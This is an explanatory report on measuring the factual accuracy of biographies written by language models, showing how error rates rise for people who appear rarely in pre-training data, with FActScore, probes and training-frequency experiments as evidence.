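# Pre-training familiarity and the accuracy of long biographies written by language models

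## How biography accuracy and familiarity are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write a biography of almost anyone. Most statements in the biography are true when the person appears often in the text the model learned from, but most can be false when the person appears rarely, even though the prose reads just as smoothly. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. To study the link between accuracy and exposure, they need one number for how accurate a biography is and another for how familiar the model is with its subject.

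The standard request is "Tell me a bio of" plus a name, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) put to three commercial systems in *FACTSCORE*. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, give an example biography of George Washington written by Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023. The text breaks into 35 claims, of which 74% are correct. It correctly describes Washington as a military man and the first president, but its claim that he studied at the College of William and Mary is marked incorrect. Errors about famous people often look like this, and newer small models make them too. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that such models mostly identify well-known athletes correctly but then add false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

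When a name is obscure, a model may fail to identify the person. It may decline to answer (abstention), pad out the information in the question, or describe somebody else's life. In the FActScore data, a model asked about John Estes described William Estes, an actor in an American police drama. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 named people and things. They gave credit only for a specific true fact that was not in the question, which kept fluent inventions from earning credit.

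### Tokens, hidden states, probes and AUROC

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection called the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the pieces that actually came next slightly more probable. Without a search tool, anything the model can write about a person comes from these adjustments and the smaller training stages that follow, rather than from a separate table of facts.

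The pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, cuts "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". Inside the model each token has a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers that changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer adds two terms to it:

$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}$$

$h_{\ell,i}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. Attention allows the hidden state at "oleon" to carry information about the whole name.

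A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict some property, without changing the model. Gottesman and Geva use a very simple probe that takes the hidden state $z$ at the last token of a name and computes $f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$, where $\theta$ holds one learned weight per entry of the vector and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output estimates the share of correct claims in the biography that the model would write. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

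AUROC is the usual measure of how well a detector separates two classes. It is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector of false claims gives two false claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two true claims scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a true claim, so the AUROC is 0.75.

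AUROC depends on which cases are included. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) points out that even a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, can tell celebrities from invented names almost perfectly. To control for name length, he chose invented names so that a detector using only the number of tokens in a name would score an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57. A probe that does much better on those names must be picking up something other than length.

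### From a biography to a score

A whole biography is too coarse a unit to mark as true or false, and so is a sentence. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. For a reply $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a reference source $C$ (in their case English Wikipedia), factual precision is the supported share:

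$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The FActScore of a model $M$ is the average over a set of prompts $X$, restricted to the prompts that the model answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

In a hypothetical example, a model writes a biography of a minor composer that splits into 20 atomic facts. Her Wikipedia article supports 13 of them, contradicts three and has no information on the other four, so the biography scores 13/20, or 65%. Each fact the article doesn't cover lowers the score as much as one it contradicts, and a wrong birth year lowers it as much as a wrong title for a minor song.

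Suppose the composer is one of four people whose biographies score 90%, 65%, 25% and 20%, for an average of 50%. If the model declines to write about the last two, the average over the remaining biographies rises to 77.5%, even though they are no more accurate than before. Counting each refusal as a zero lowers the average to 38.75%, which penalizes the model for declining to write biographies that would have been mostly wrong.

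How refusals are scored affects the comparison between models. ChatGPT's published score of 58.3% covers only the 85.8% of prompts it answered, while the older InstructGPT scored 42.5% and answered nearly every prompt. Counting refusals as zeros lowers the scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, which removes about half of ChatGPT's lead. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score, which seems like the minimum a paper should report.

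*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model tuned for factuality with another team's method had learned to give one-word answers. On general fact-seeking prompts, its precision was 0.101 when empty replies were counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. On biographies, it had the highest precision of all the models tested but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per reply.

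Precision does not account for omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall, or how much of what belongs in the biography appears there, for the same 183 people that the 2023 study used. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) keeps "Tell me a bio of" but adds instructions to omit uncertain details and to put one fact in each sentence, so scores from its prompt are not comparable with scores from the bare one.

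### Split, retrieve, verify

Human checking cost about $4 per biography in 2023, so nearly all later work automates it in three steps. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, a retriever finds passages relevant to each fact, and a second language model judges whether the passages support it. In the original version, InstructGPT split the text. The retriever then fetched five passages of up to 256 tokens each from the subject's Wikipedia page, and the judge received the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?".

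The judge is also a language model, and its own associations can affect its verdicts. Given the false statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, it answered "True", apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. To reduce such errors, a second test hides each token of the fact in turn and measures how well it can be predicted from the reference text. A fact counts as supported only if it passes both tests. With the better variant for each system, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one. Single verdicts are much less reliable than these averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

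The same holds for newer scorers. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore, a 2024 method that keeps only checkable claims and compares each with ten web search results. Two runs on the same replies produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. On 300 claims that two people labelled by hand, VeriScore matched their consensus 84% of the time. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so its precision figures are more likely too low than too high. One reason is that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing about it, which presumably lowers scores most for people with little information online.

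Shared names also make accuracy harder to measure for obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) applied the three steps to rivers, disasters and car models, and found that duplicate names become more common as the subjects get rarer. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. If the retriever picks the wrong one, true statements will be counted as errors.

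### Estimating familiarity

Context familiarity is how much exposure a model had during pre-training to a subject, or to a particular combination of people, places and dates. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so every study uses a proxy.

Wikipedia page views are the most common measure of familiarity, largely because many developers do not publish their corpora. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly views to estimate how often a subject is discussed on the web. But views measure how much people read about a subject, while a model learns from what people write. Views can also reflect interest that came too late for training. Interest in Greenland, for example, rose after the corpus of OLMo 3 (an open model whose training text is public) had closed. Views in one language may also be a poor guide to views in another. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of only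 0.16 between English and Chinese page views for natural disasters.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested how well page views stand in for the number of times a person's name occurs in pre-training data. They could count the names directly because OLMo 3's corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens is searchable. From 5,000 randomly drawn people, they kept the 200 whose names occur least often and the 200 whose names occur most often. They counted page views only up to the date of the corpus. The rank correlation between page views and name counts was 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

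That figure flatters page views somewhat. Two equal groups that do not overlap on either measure give a rank correlation of 0.75 by themselves, even if the order inside each group is random. Within the frequent group the correlation was 0.557, and within the rare group it was 0.003. Page views can separate celebrities from unknowns, then, but they seem close to useless for ranking the unknowns. (Some of that zero may come from a lack of spread in the counts at the bottom.)

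Counting names in the corpus is more direct, if the corpus is open. The count misses "she", "the composer" and bare surnames, and it includes namesakes. Mozafari and colleagues add up the counts for each person's aliases, leaving out ambiguous ones. *LMEnt* (2025) links each mention to a specific entity, such as a person or a city. Linking found more correct mentions than plain string matching for 66% to 80% of the entities. It still misses some mentions, so Min and colleagues sorted their 183 people by the larger of the linked count and the page views.

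A name count also doesn't measure what the surrounding text contains. The engineers on the author list of GPT-5's system card (OpenAI's safety report on that model) are named in a prominent document, but on average only 9% of the models Li and Shi tested could state a specific fact about a given engineer.

The third kind of proxy counts how often two entities appear together. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) counts how often a subject and the answer to a question about it appear within 50 words of each other in the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks individual and joint counts up to each training checkpoint. Joint counts suit biographies because each statement in a biography links the person to something else. A singer's name may appear thousands of times in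 the training data but never near the name of her school. Joint counts can also serve as training labels for an error detector. However, they don't show how two entities are related. A city that often appears near a person's name may be where the person was born, worked or died.

In tests by Gottesman and Geva, page views correlated with the accuracy of biographies, measured by FActScore, at no more than about 0.37, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for probes on hidden states. Part of the gap arises because a few people have enormous page views and the correlation they used measures linear relationships. After a logarithm and a cut-off were applied, the correlation for page views rose to 0.65 for Vicuna 13B, an open chat model from 2023, close to the probe's 0.66. The probe kept a clearer lead for the other model in the comparison.

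### Why familiarity is not fame

A person's fame in a given country at a given time is fixed, but their familiarity varies from model to model and grows as a model trains. Brzezinka shows this with 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Polish Wikipedia page views. He trained a probe in each of twelve models to score how familiar a name is, and compared the scores with the page views. The rank correlation was 0.57 in Bielik 11B, a model built for Polish, and 0.11 in the larger Qwen3 14B, which has no Polish focus.

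His before-and-after pairs are more convincing than comparisons between model families, which differ in many ways. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.19, and the model that Polish developers made from it by continuing pre-training on Polish text scored 0.36. In a second pair, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.28. This is a single-author preprint with four model families, but the change in the corpus is the obvious explanation for the higher scores, because the writers and athletes had not become better known.

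Something can also be famous but leave little text behind. The website tuixue.online tracked openings for US visa appointments and had close to a million users at its peak, yet only 39% of the models that Li and Shi tested recognised it. They attribute this to people passing on what the site did but seldom writing down its name.

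## Error rates for well-known and little-known people

In the FActScore study, Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's statements about the best-known people but only 16% of its statements about the least known. Min and colleagues ran the study in 2023 on systems that developers have since replaced, so its figures do not describe current ones. The study still merits a detailed description because researchers continue to use its list of people and because the main doubts about the result concern its design.

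### The 2023 human study

All 183 people in the study had Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues sorted candidates into five levels of rarity. Someone counted as "very rare" if the larger of their page views and linked mentions was below 100, and as "very frequent" if it was 100,000 or more. They crossed these levels with four world regions of citizenship and drew people evenly from the 20 resulting groups, which should give each level roughly the same mix of regions. Otherwise, lower accuracy for rarer people might only have reflected that they more often come from countries about which there is little English text.

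The design also leaves only about 37 people at each level, and fewer when a system declines to write about some of them, so a figure like 16% could probably change by several points with a different sample of people.

Freelance fact-checkers labelled every atomic fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Irrelevant facts count against the score even if they are true. For example, one biography said that Ylona Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, which Wikipedia did not support, so the fact that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show counted as irrelevant. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT, and 88% of those from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers.

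The shares below cover only the biographies that each system actually wrote.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | no | no | yes |
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (the FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

All three systems became less precise as the people they wrote about became less well known. For ChatGPT, the share of facts that failed the check rose from about one in five to more than four in five.

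PerplexityAI used search, so it could have earned a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page. Yet its precision also fell, by 50% in relative terms between the best-known and the least-known people, and by 64% when Min and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of atomic facts. ChatGPT's relative fall was 80%. Search reduced the effect of obscurity but did not remove it, whereas earlier studies of short answers had found that retrieval made accuracy robust to rarity.

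Much of PerplexityAI's drop in accuracy may have little to do with what its model learned in pre-training. Irrelevant facts lowered its accuracy more than unsupported ones did. An irrelevant sentence appeared in 24.7% of its biographies, compared with 1.3% of ChatGPT's, because PerplexityAI often copied off-topic search results. Searches for obscure names presumably return more of these. Min and colleagues also sorted 30 of its unsupported facts by cause. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For example, PerplexityAI called the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Another seven were claims that the relevant pages would have mentioned if they were true, and five were opinions copied from Wikipedia as if they were facts. Citations did not help identify errors, since 36.0% of supported sentences had one and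 so did 37.6% of unsupported ones. The drops for ChatGPT and InstructGPT are better evidence about the effect of familiarity, because both wrote without search results.

Min and colleagues then automatically scored 12 systems on 500 other people. GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT, but it stated more facts per biography (61 versus 37) and declined less often. Larger versions of the same model also did better. But an average over everyone can rise because a model has learned more about obscure people or because it makes fewer mistakes about famous ones, so the results would have to be split by rarity to tell which happened.

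### Newer models

One such split comes from a paper about copyright. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, wanted to stop language models from reproducing protected books. Their method blends a large model with a small one that they had trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each next token $y$, it combines the probabilities that the two models assign:

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{small}}(y)^{1-\beta}\; p_{\text{large}}(y)^{\beta}$$

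The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A budget limits how far the blend may move from the small model, so a bigger budget allows a larger $\beta$ and a text closer to what the large model would write alone.

He and colleagues suspected that the method would also suppress true but little-known facts, because the small model had never learned them. They used the blend to write biographies of the 183 FActScore people and compared the precision at each level of rarity as the budget grew. The large model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The small one had 1.8 billion parameters and a precision of only 9% overall, and it did badly at every level. As the budget grew, the blend's precision rose at every level until it reached Llama's precision without the blend. It rose quickly for frequent names, but for rare and very rare ones it rose slowly and levelled off at "substantially lower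 precision", which He and colleagues attributed to Llama's own unreliability on such people.

The gap in error rates between well-known and little-known people was still present in a newer and fairly large model, even though the prompt asked for "only factual information that you are confident in", which might be expected to help most with obscure people. The scores are not comparable with those of 2023 because the prompt, the judge and the reference source were all different. The rarity labels were not updated, so an obscure person who has become famous since then still counts as obscure.

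Because everyone on the FActScore list has a Wikipedia page, even its "very rare" people are better documented than most people alive. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) included less documented subjects. It used 7,919 names of people and things from real chatbot conversations, half of which had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models wrote 118,785 texts about these subjects, and an automatic checker compared the texts with material from web searches. The models consistently made more errors about subjects without a page. Whether a subject has a page is a crude measure of familiarity, and the names come from many domains besides biography, so the result is better evidence that errors increase as familiarity falls than of how much they increase.

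There is little evidence on how the newest models' error rates differ between well-known and little-known people. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 90 Chinese Wikipedia entries, divided equally into long-tail, medium and popular groups with boundaries at 1,000 and 100,000 page views a month. They also calculated FActScores for descriptions of Chinese subjects by 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they report one average per model instead of a rate per popularity group. Their main question was whether models can detect errors in a finished text. For English they used the biographies in HALoGEN, a 2025 hallucination benchmark, again without separating well-known from little-known people. They used both sets to identify the kinds of detail that models get wrong, and found that numbers and dates were among the worst.

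None of these studies measures how precision varies with rarity for a 2026 frontier model writing without search, so the 80% and 16% figures can't be taken as the error pattern of a current system. It seems unlikely that the gap has closed altogether, given how few of the models Li and Shi tested recognised the engineers on GPT-5's author list. But they tested only recognition, which doesn't show how much of a full biography would be wrong.

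### Short Wikipedia pages

The most obvious objection to the 2023 result is that FActScore gives no credit for true facts that Wikipedia leaves out. An obscure person's article may be only a few sentences long, while the long articles about famous people leave out much less. This lowers the scores for obscure people most and makes the gap between the two groups look larger than it is.

Min and colleagues checked how often this happened. They took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of people in the "rare" and "very rare" levels and searched the entire web for support. They found support for three. One was the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which her Wikipedia page did not mention but Google Books listed.

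A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If $p$ is the measured precision and $u$ is the share of rejected facts that are actually true, the corrected precision is

$$p' = p + u(1-p)$$

If 10% of the rejected facts are true ($u = 0.10$), ChatGPT's precision on the least-known people rises from 16% ($p = 0.16$) to about 24%. For it to reach 80%, about 76% of the rejected facts would have to be true. The estimate of $u$ comes from a small sample, with three true facts out of 30, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 27%. Even at 27%, the corrected precision would be just under 40%.

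A more pessimistic error rate comes from VeriScore, which is unrelated to this study. It was wrong about 35% of the claims it rejected in Amatya and colleagues' hand-labelled sample. If the same rate applied here, the score for the least-known people would rise from 16% to 45% and the score for the best-known from 80% to 87%. The gap would shrink by about a third but remain large.

A web search can also miss things, of course. No page may record where a minor official went to school or what his parents did. But a model has to learn such a fact from text, and much of its training text comes from the web. If a thorough search finds no page that supports a claim, a model that happened to get it right was probably guessing. (Books that are not online and pages that have since disappeared are exceptions.)

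Short encyclopedia articles cannot be the only reason for the lower measured accuracy on obscure people, because later studies found the same gap without depending on Wikipedia pages. Zhao and colleagues built their reference material from web searches, and He and colleagues checked each claim against five Google search snippets. However, the web as a whole also contains less about obscure people than about famous ones, so limited reference material may still explain part of the gap.

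Wikipedia has other faults as a reference, but most have no obvious connection with rarity. Its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gives two dates for his becoming ambassador to the Holy See, 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table. Some facts are also open to interpretation. The article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title because of the metal detector, although Alexander Graham Bell had made one in 1881, some fifty years earlier. About 70% of the disagreements between the fact-checkers were over debatable facts of this kind. This adds noise to the scores, but it seems unlikely to have produced a fall from 80% to 16%.

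### Shared names

Several people may share one name, and scorers can go wrong on this in two opposite ways.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied biographies that mix up people with the same name. When they asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for a biography of Dick Hanley, it combined the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the date of death of an American football figure of the same name, who died in 1970. Each fact is true of one of the two men, so a scorer that checks facts one at a time and accepts support from either man's page gives the text 100%, even though readers would take the two men for one person.

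Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, has an extra step. Readers without outside knowledge first decide how many individuals the text appears to describe, which divides the list of facts $A_y$ into groups $A_{y,1}, \dots, A_{y,N}$. Each group then gets the one Wikipedia page that fits it best, $C_i^*$, and only that page can support its facts:

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[C_i^* \text{ supports } a]$$

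Suppose a biography appears to describe one man but takes six of its ten facts from the swimmer's page and four from the other Hanley's. It scores 10/10 on FActScore and 6/10 on D-FActScore. A text that openly describes two namesakes in turn loses no points on D-FActScore, because its facts form two groups, each with its own page. In one of Chiang and Lee's real examples, a biography of John Hemming combined the life of a historian and explorer with the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

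The test used 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. The models wrote from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, which often covered several people with the same name. In the human evaluation, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for a Llama and a Tulu model (both open chat models of the time), while ChatGPT was much better at keeping people with the same name apart.

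This error raises the scores of people whom the models confuse with others, and obscure people are more likely to be confused in this way. Many men have been named George Washington, but a model asked about that name will almost certainly describe the president. The pattern that Braslavski and colleagues found for rivers, disasters and car models is consistent with this. So if the scorer accepts support from any namesake's page, the least-known people get scores that are too high, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. It is hard to tell how much wider from Chiang and Lee's numbers, because the two researchers chose only ambiguous names and gave the models the conflicting pages.

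The opposite error occurs if the scorer checks every claim against the page of one intended person. The prompt gives only a name, so a model may write an accurate account of a better-known namesake and get no credit. This usually happens when the intended person is obscure, so it lowers the scores for little-known people and exaggerates the gap between them and well-known people.

Detected mix-ups between people seem to have been rare in the 2023 study. When a biography described somebody else, as happened with John Estes and the actor William Estes, the fact-checkers marked the sentences as irrelevant. Sentences that were irrelevant in their own right, rather than because they built on an earlier false claim, appeared in only two of ChatGPT's 157 biographies (1.3%). This count could have missed some mix-ups, since the fact-checkers may have labelled facts about a person with exactly the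 same name "not supported". But such cases could explain the whole gap in accuracy between well-known and little-known people only if most of ChatGPT's biographies of the least-known people were accurate accounts of somebody else. Even a correct biography of another man would fail a user who wanted to know about the obscure John Estes.

### Refusals

FActScore excludes refusals, so the score at each level of rarity covers only the people a model agreed to write about. ChatGPT declined to write about 26 of the 183 people. If all 26 were in the rarest level, its score there would be based on only about 11 biographies. The refusals were probably spread more widely, but they are another reason not to rely on the exact figure of 16%.

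A model that declines sensibly will decline when its biography would be least accurate. The obscure people left in the sample are then those it can describe more accurately, so their group's average score is too high. Suppose ChatGPT refused to write about 13 of the 37 least-known people and the other 24 biographies averaged 16%. If it had written the missing 13 and got nothing right, the group's average would have been about 10%. Refusals would exaggerate the gap between well-known and little-known people only if a model declined to write about obscure people it could describe accurately and wrote about those it couldn't. That seems perverse, though how well models choose when to decline is a separate question.

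Partial admissions of ignorance have a small effect in the other direction, because the rules Min and colleagues used to remove refusals could miss them. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore "is not well-documented", and this counted as an unsupported fact. Such honest remarks are presumably more common in biographies of obscure people, so they lower those scores a little.

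Refusals cannot have created the gap, because InstructGPT answered all but one of the 183 prompts and its precision also fell with rarity. He and colleagues used a base Llama model, which had not had the later training that teaches chat models to follow instructions and decline requests. It too was much less precise about rare people than about frequent ones.

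## How repeated exposure in training makes facts recallable

Biographies of little-known people could contain more errors for reasons other than the training data, for example because questions about obscure people are harder. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether training data was the cause. They used trivia questions instead of biographies, because a question with one short answer can be matched to the training documents that might have taught the model that answer.

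### Counting and deleting documents

Kandpal and colleagues used software that identifies people and places in text to search 2.1 terabytes of training data. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

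The counts are rough. When the researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may include only three or four that state the fact. Still, counting documents that mention both entities predicted accuracy better than simpler counts did. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy had no correlation with how often either entity appeared alone. A person's general fame therefore doesn't seem to help a model recall a fact that its training data rarely states.

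Kandpal and colleagues measured human annotators' accuracy to test whether questions about rare facts are harder. The humans were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. Because the humans had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, this result mostly rules out confusing questions as the cause and gives little evidence about how hard the facts are to remember.

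Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. They then took 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and the second model trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. So the relevant documents do make the model more accurate. The experiment only compares all of the documents with none of them, so it doesn't show how much the tenth or the hundredth one adds.

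*When Not to Trust Language Models* covers obscure subjects more thoroughly with PopQA, a test of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. For almost every kind, models were more accurate on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-NeoX 20B answered 25%, but on the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects they scored only 19% and 16%. Larger models improved mostly on questions about well-known subjects.

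Some of those correct answers may have been guesses. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, probably because the name often suggests the country. Names reveal much less about an occupation or a director, and on those questions the larger models' accuracy depended heavily on the subject's popularity. A biography contains both kinds of fact, so a model can get an unknown person's nationality right without having learned anything about them.

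Kandpal and colleagues found slightly more benefit from size. BLOOM models improved steadily on rare facts as they grew, but so slowly that they would need about a quadrillion parameters to perform well. That figure is a very long extrapolation from 2022 models and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### Training on invented people

Well-known people appear more often on the web, but also in more varied texts and more reliable sources, so it is hard to tell which of these helps a model recall facts about them. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing people and controlling exactly what the training data includes about each one.

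*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses invented biographies adapted from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Each person has a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. One of them, James Frida Zhu, was born in Shanghai and has a degree in statistics. His name and other attributes give no clue to his birthplace, so a model can reliably get it right only if it has learned it.

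A program writes each biography by choosing a sentence pattern for each of the six attributes and shuffling the resulting sentences. Each attribute has 25 patterns. For each person, the researchers kept five of these out of training and used them for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had memorised. In the standard run, a model with 44 million parameters learned about 64,000 people. It trained for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person.

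The researchers tracked the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. Suppose attribute $a$ has $K_a$ equally likely values. A model that has learned the list of values but nothing about individual people can do no better than give each value a probability of $1/K_a$. Its average loss over the six attributes is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6} \ln K_a$$

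There were 200 universities, so a model that has learned nothing about particular people gives the right one a probability of 0.5%. If the loss falls below $L_0$, the model must have learned something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. The model quickly learned which values were possible, and its loss fell to $L_0$. Then the loss stayed there for a long time, even though the model trained on more biographies. Finally, the loss fell again as the model learned which attributes belonged to which person.

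The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. This may be because the model must train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the values go with the name, and with more people those biographies come further apart. Another possible explanation is that the model must first learn to attend to the name when it predicts a value, and until it does, training spreads its corrections over irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested the second explanation by giving an untrained model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau. The new model learned without a plateau.

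The most direct evidence on familiarity comes from a smaller experiment in their appendix. They trained a model on biographies of 128,000 people and made 8,000 of them "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. The published settings imply roughly 90 biographies for each celebrity and 11 for each of the others.

After training, the model was confident and correct about the celebrities but only about 50% accurate about the people who appeared less often. Both groups had the same kinds of attributes and were described with the same sentence patterns, so the difference in accuracy must come from how often they appeared in the training data. Further training on the less frequent people raised the model's accuracy about them to nearly 70%.

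Repetition seems to work similarly in larger models. Zucchet and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Chang and colleagues added facts to the training data of a large language model. Each encounter with a fact slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, and the gain faded until the next encounter. A fact that appears often is repeated before much of the previous gain has faded.

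Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people it had never seen. Its loss on them rose above $L_0$ because it confidently gave wrong answers. With appropriate uncertainty, it would have spread its probability evenly over the possible values and stayed at $L_0$. Suppose it puts 90% of its probability on one wrong major and divides the rest evenly among the other 99. The correct major then gets about 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% it would get from an even spread.

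This overconfidence appeared at about the same time as the model began to learn facts about specific individuals. However, the model was less confident about unseen people than about those it had learned, so its probabilities still helped somewhat to indicate which answers were likely to be wrong. The models were small and trained only on biographies, and most experiments used a single run.

### How many exposures a fact needs

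In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of information models store about invented people. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A person's attributes came to about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. For a model with 100 million parameters, this is equivalent to complete records for about 3.8 million people at 1,000 exposures and 1.9 million at 100.

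The number of exposures a fact needs depends on how much else the model has to store, and it isn't always in the hundreds. In one of the runs by Zucchet and colleagues, a model reached 98% accuracy on 83,000 people after about 25 biographies of each. Those people's attributes amounted to only about a tenth of a bit per parameter, so the model had plenty of spare capacity.

Real training data also contains a lot of text that isn't worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each of them 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, the capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in the junk-free run with 100 exposures. Junk therefore does the most harm to rarer facts. Putting a special marker before the useful text, as a web address could mark a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss at 100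 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Recall may therefore depend on where a fact appears as well as how often, and a simple count of names doesn't measure where.

Repeating a fact isn't enough to make it recallable if the wording never changes. In 2023 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a single fixed biography for each of 100,000 people, repeated hundreds of times. The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had also memorised. It answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly, and most of those were about birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

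Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. It was 41% when only the wording varied and 70% when only the order varied. When the text is always the same, the model can learn to predict the employer from the preceding sentences without connecting it to the person's name. A question that contains only the name then lacks the text the model uses to make that prediction.

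The difference between repetition and variety matters for obscure people because much of the web's text about them may be copies of one page. A thousand copies would raise the name count without adding variety. Famous people are written about both often and in varied ways. This coverage may also help the model recall facts about other people a little. When Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some of the people in the training data, the model became better at answering questions about the rest.

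### Facts that appear only once

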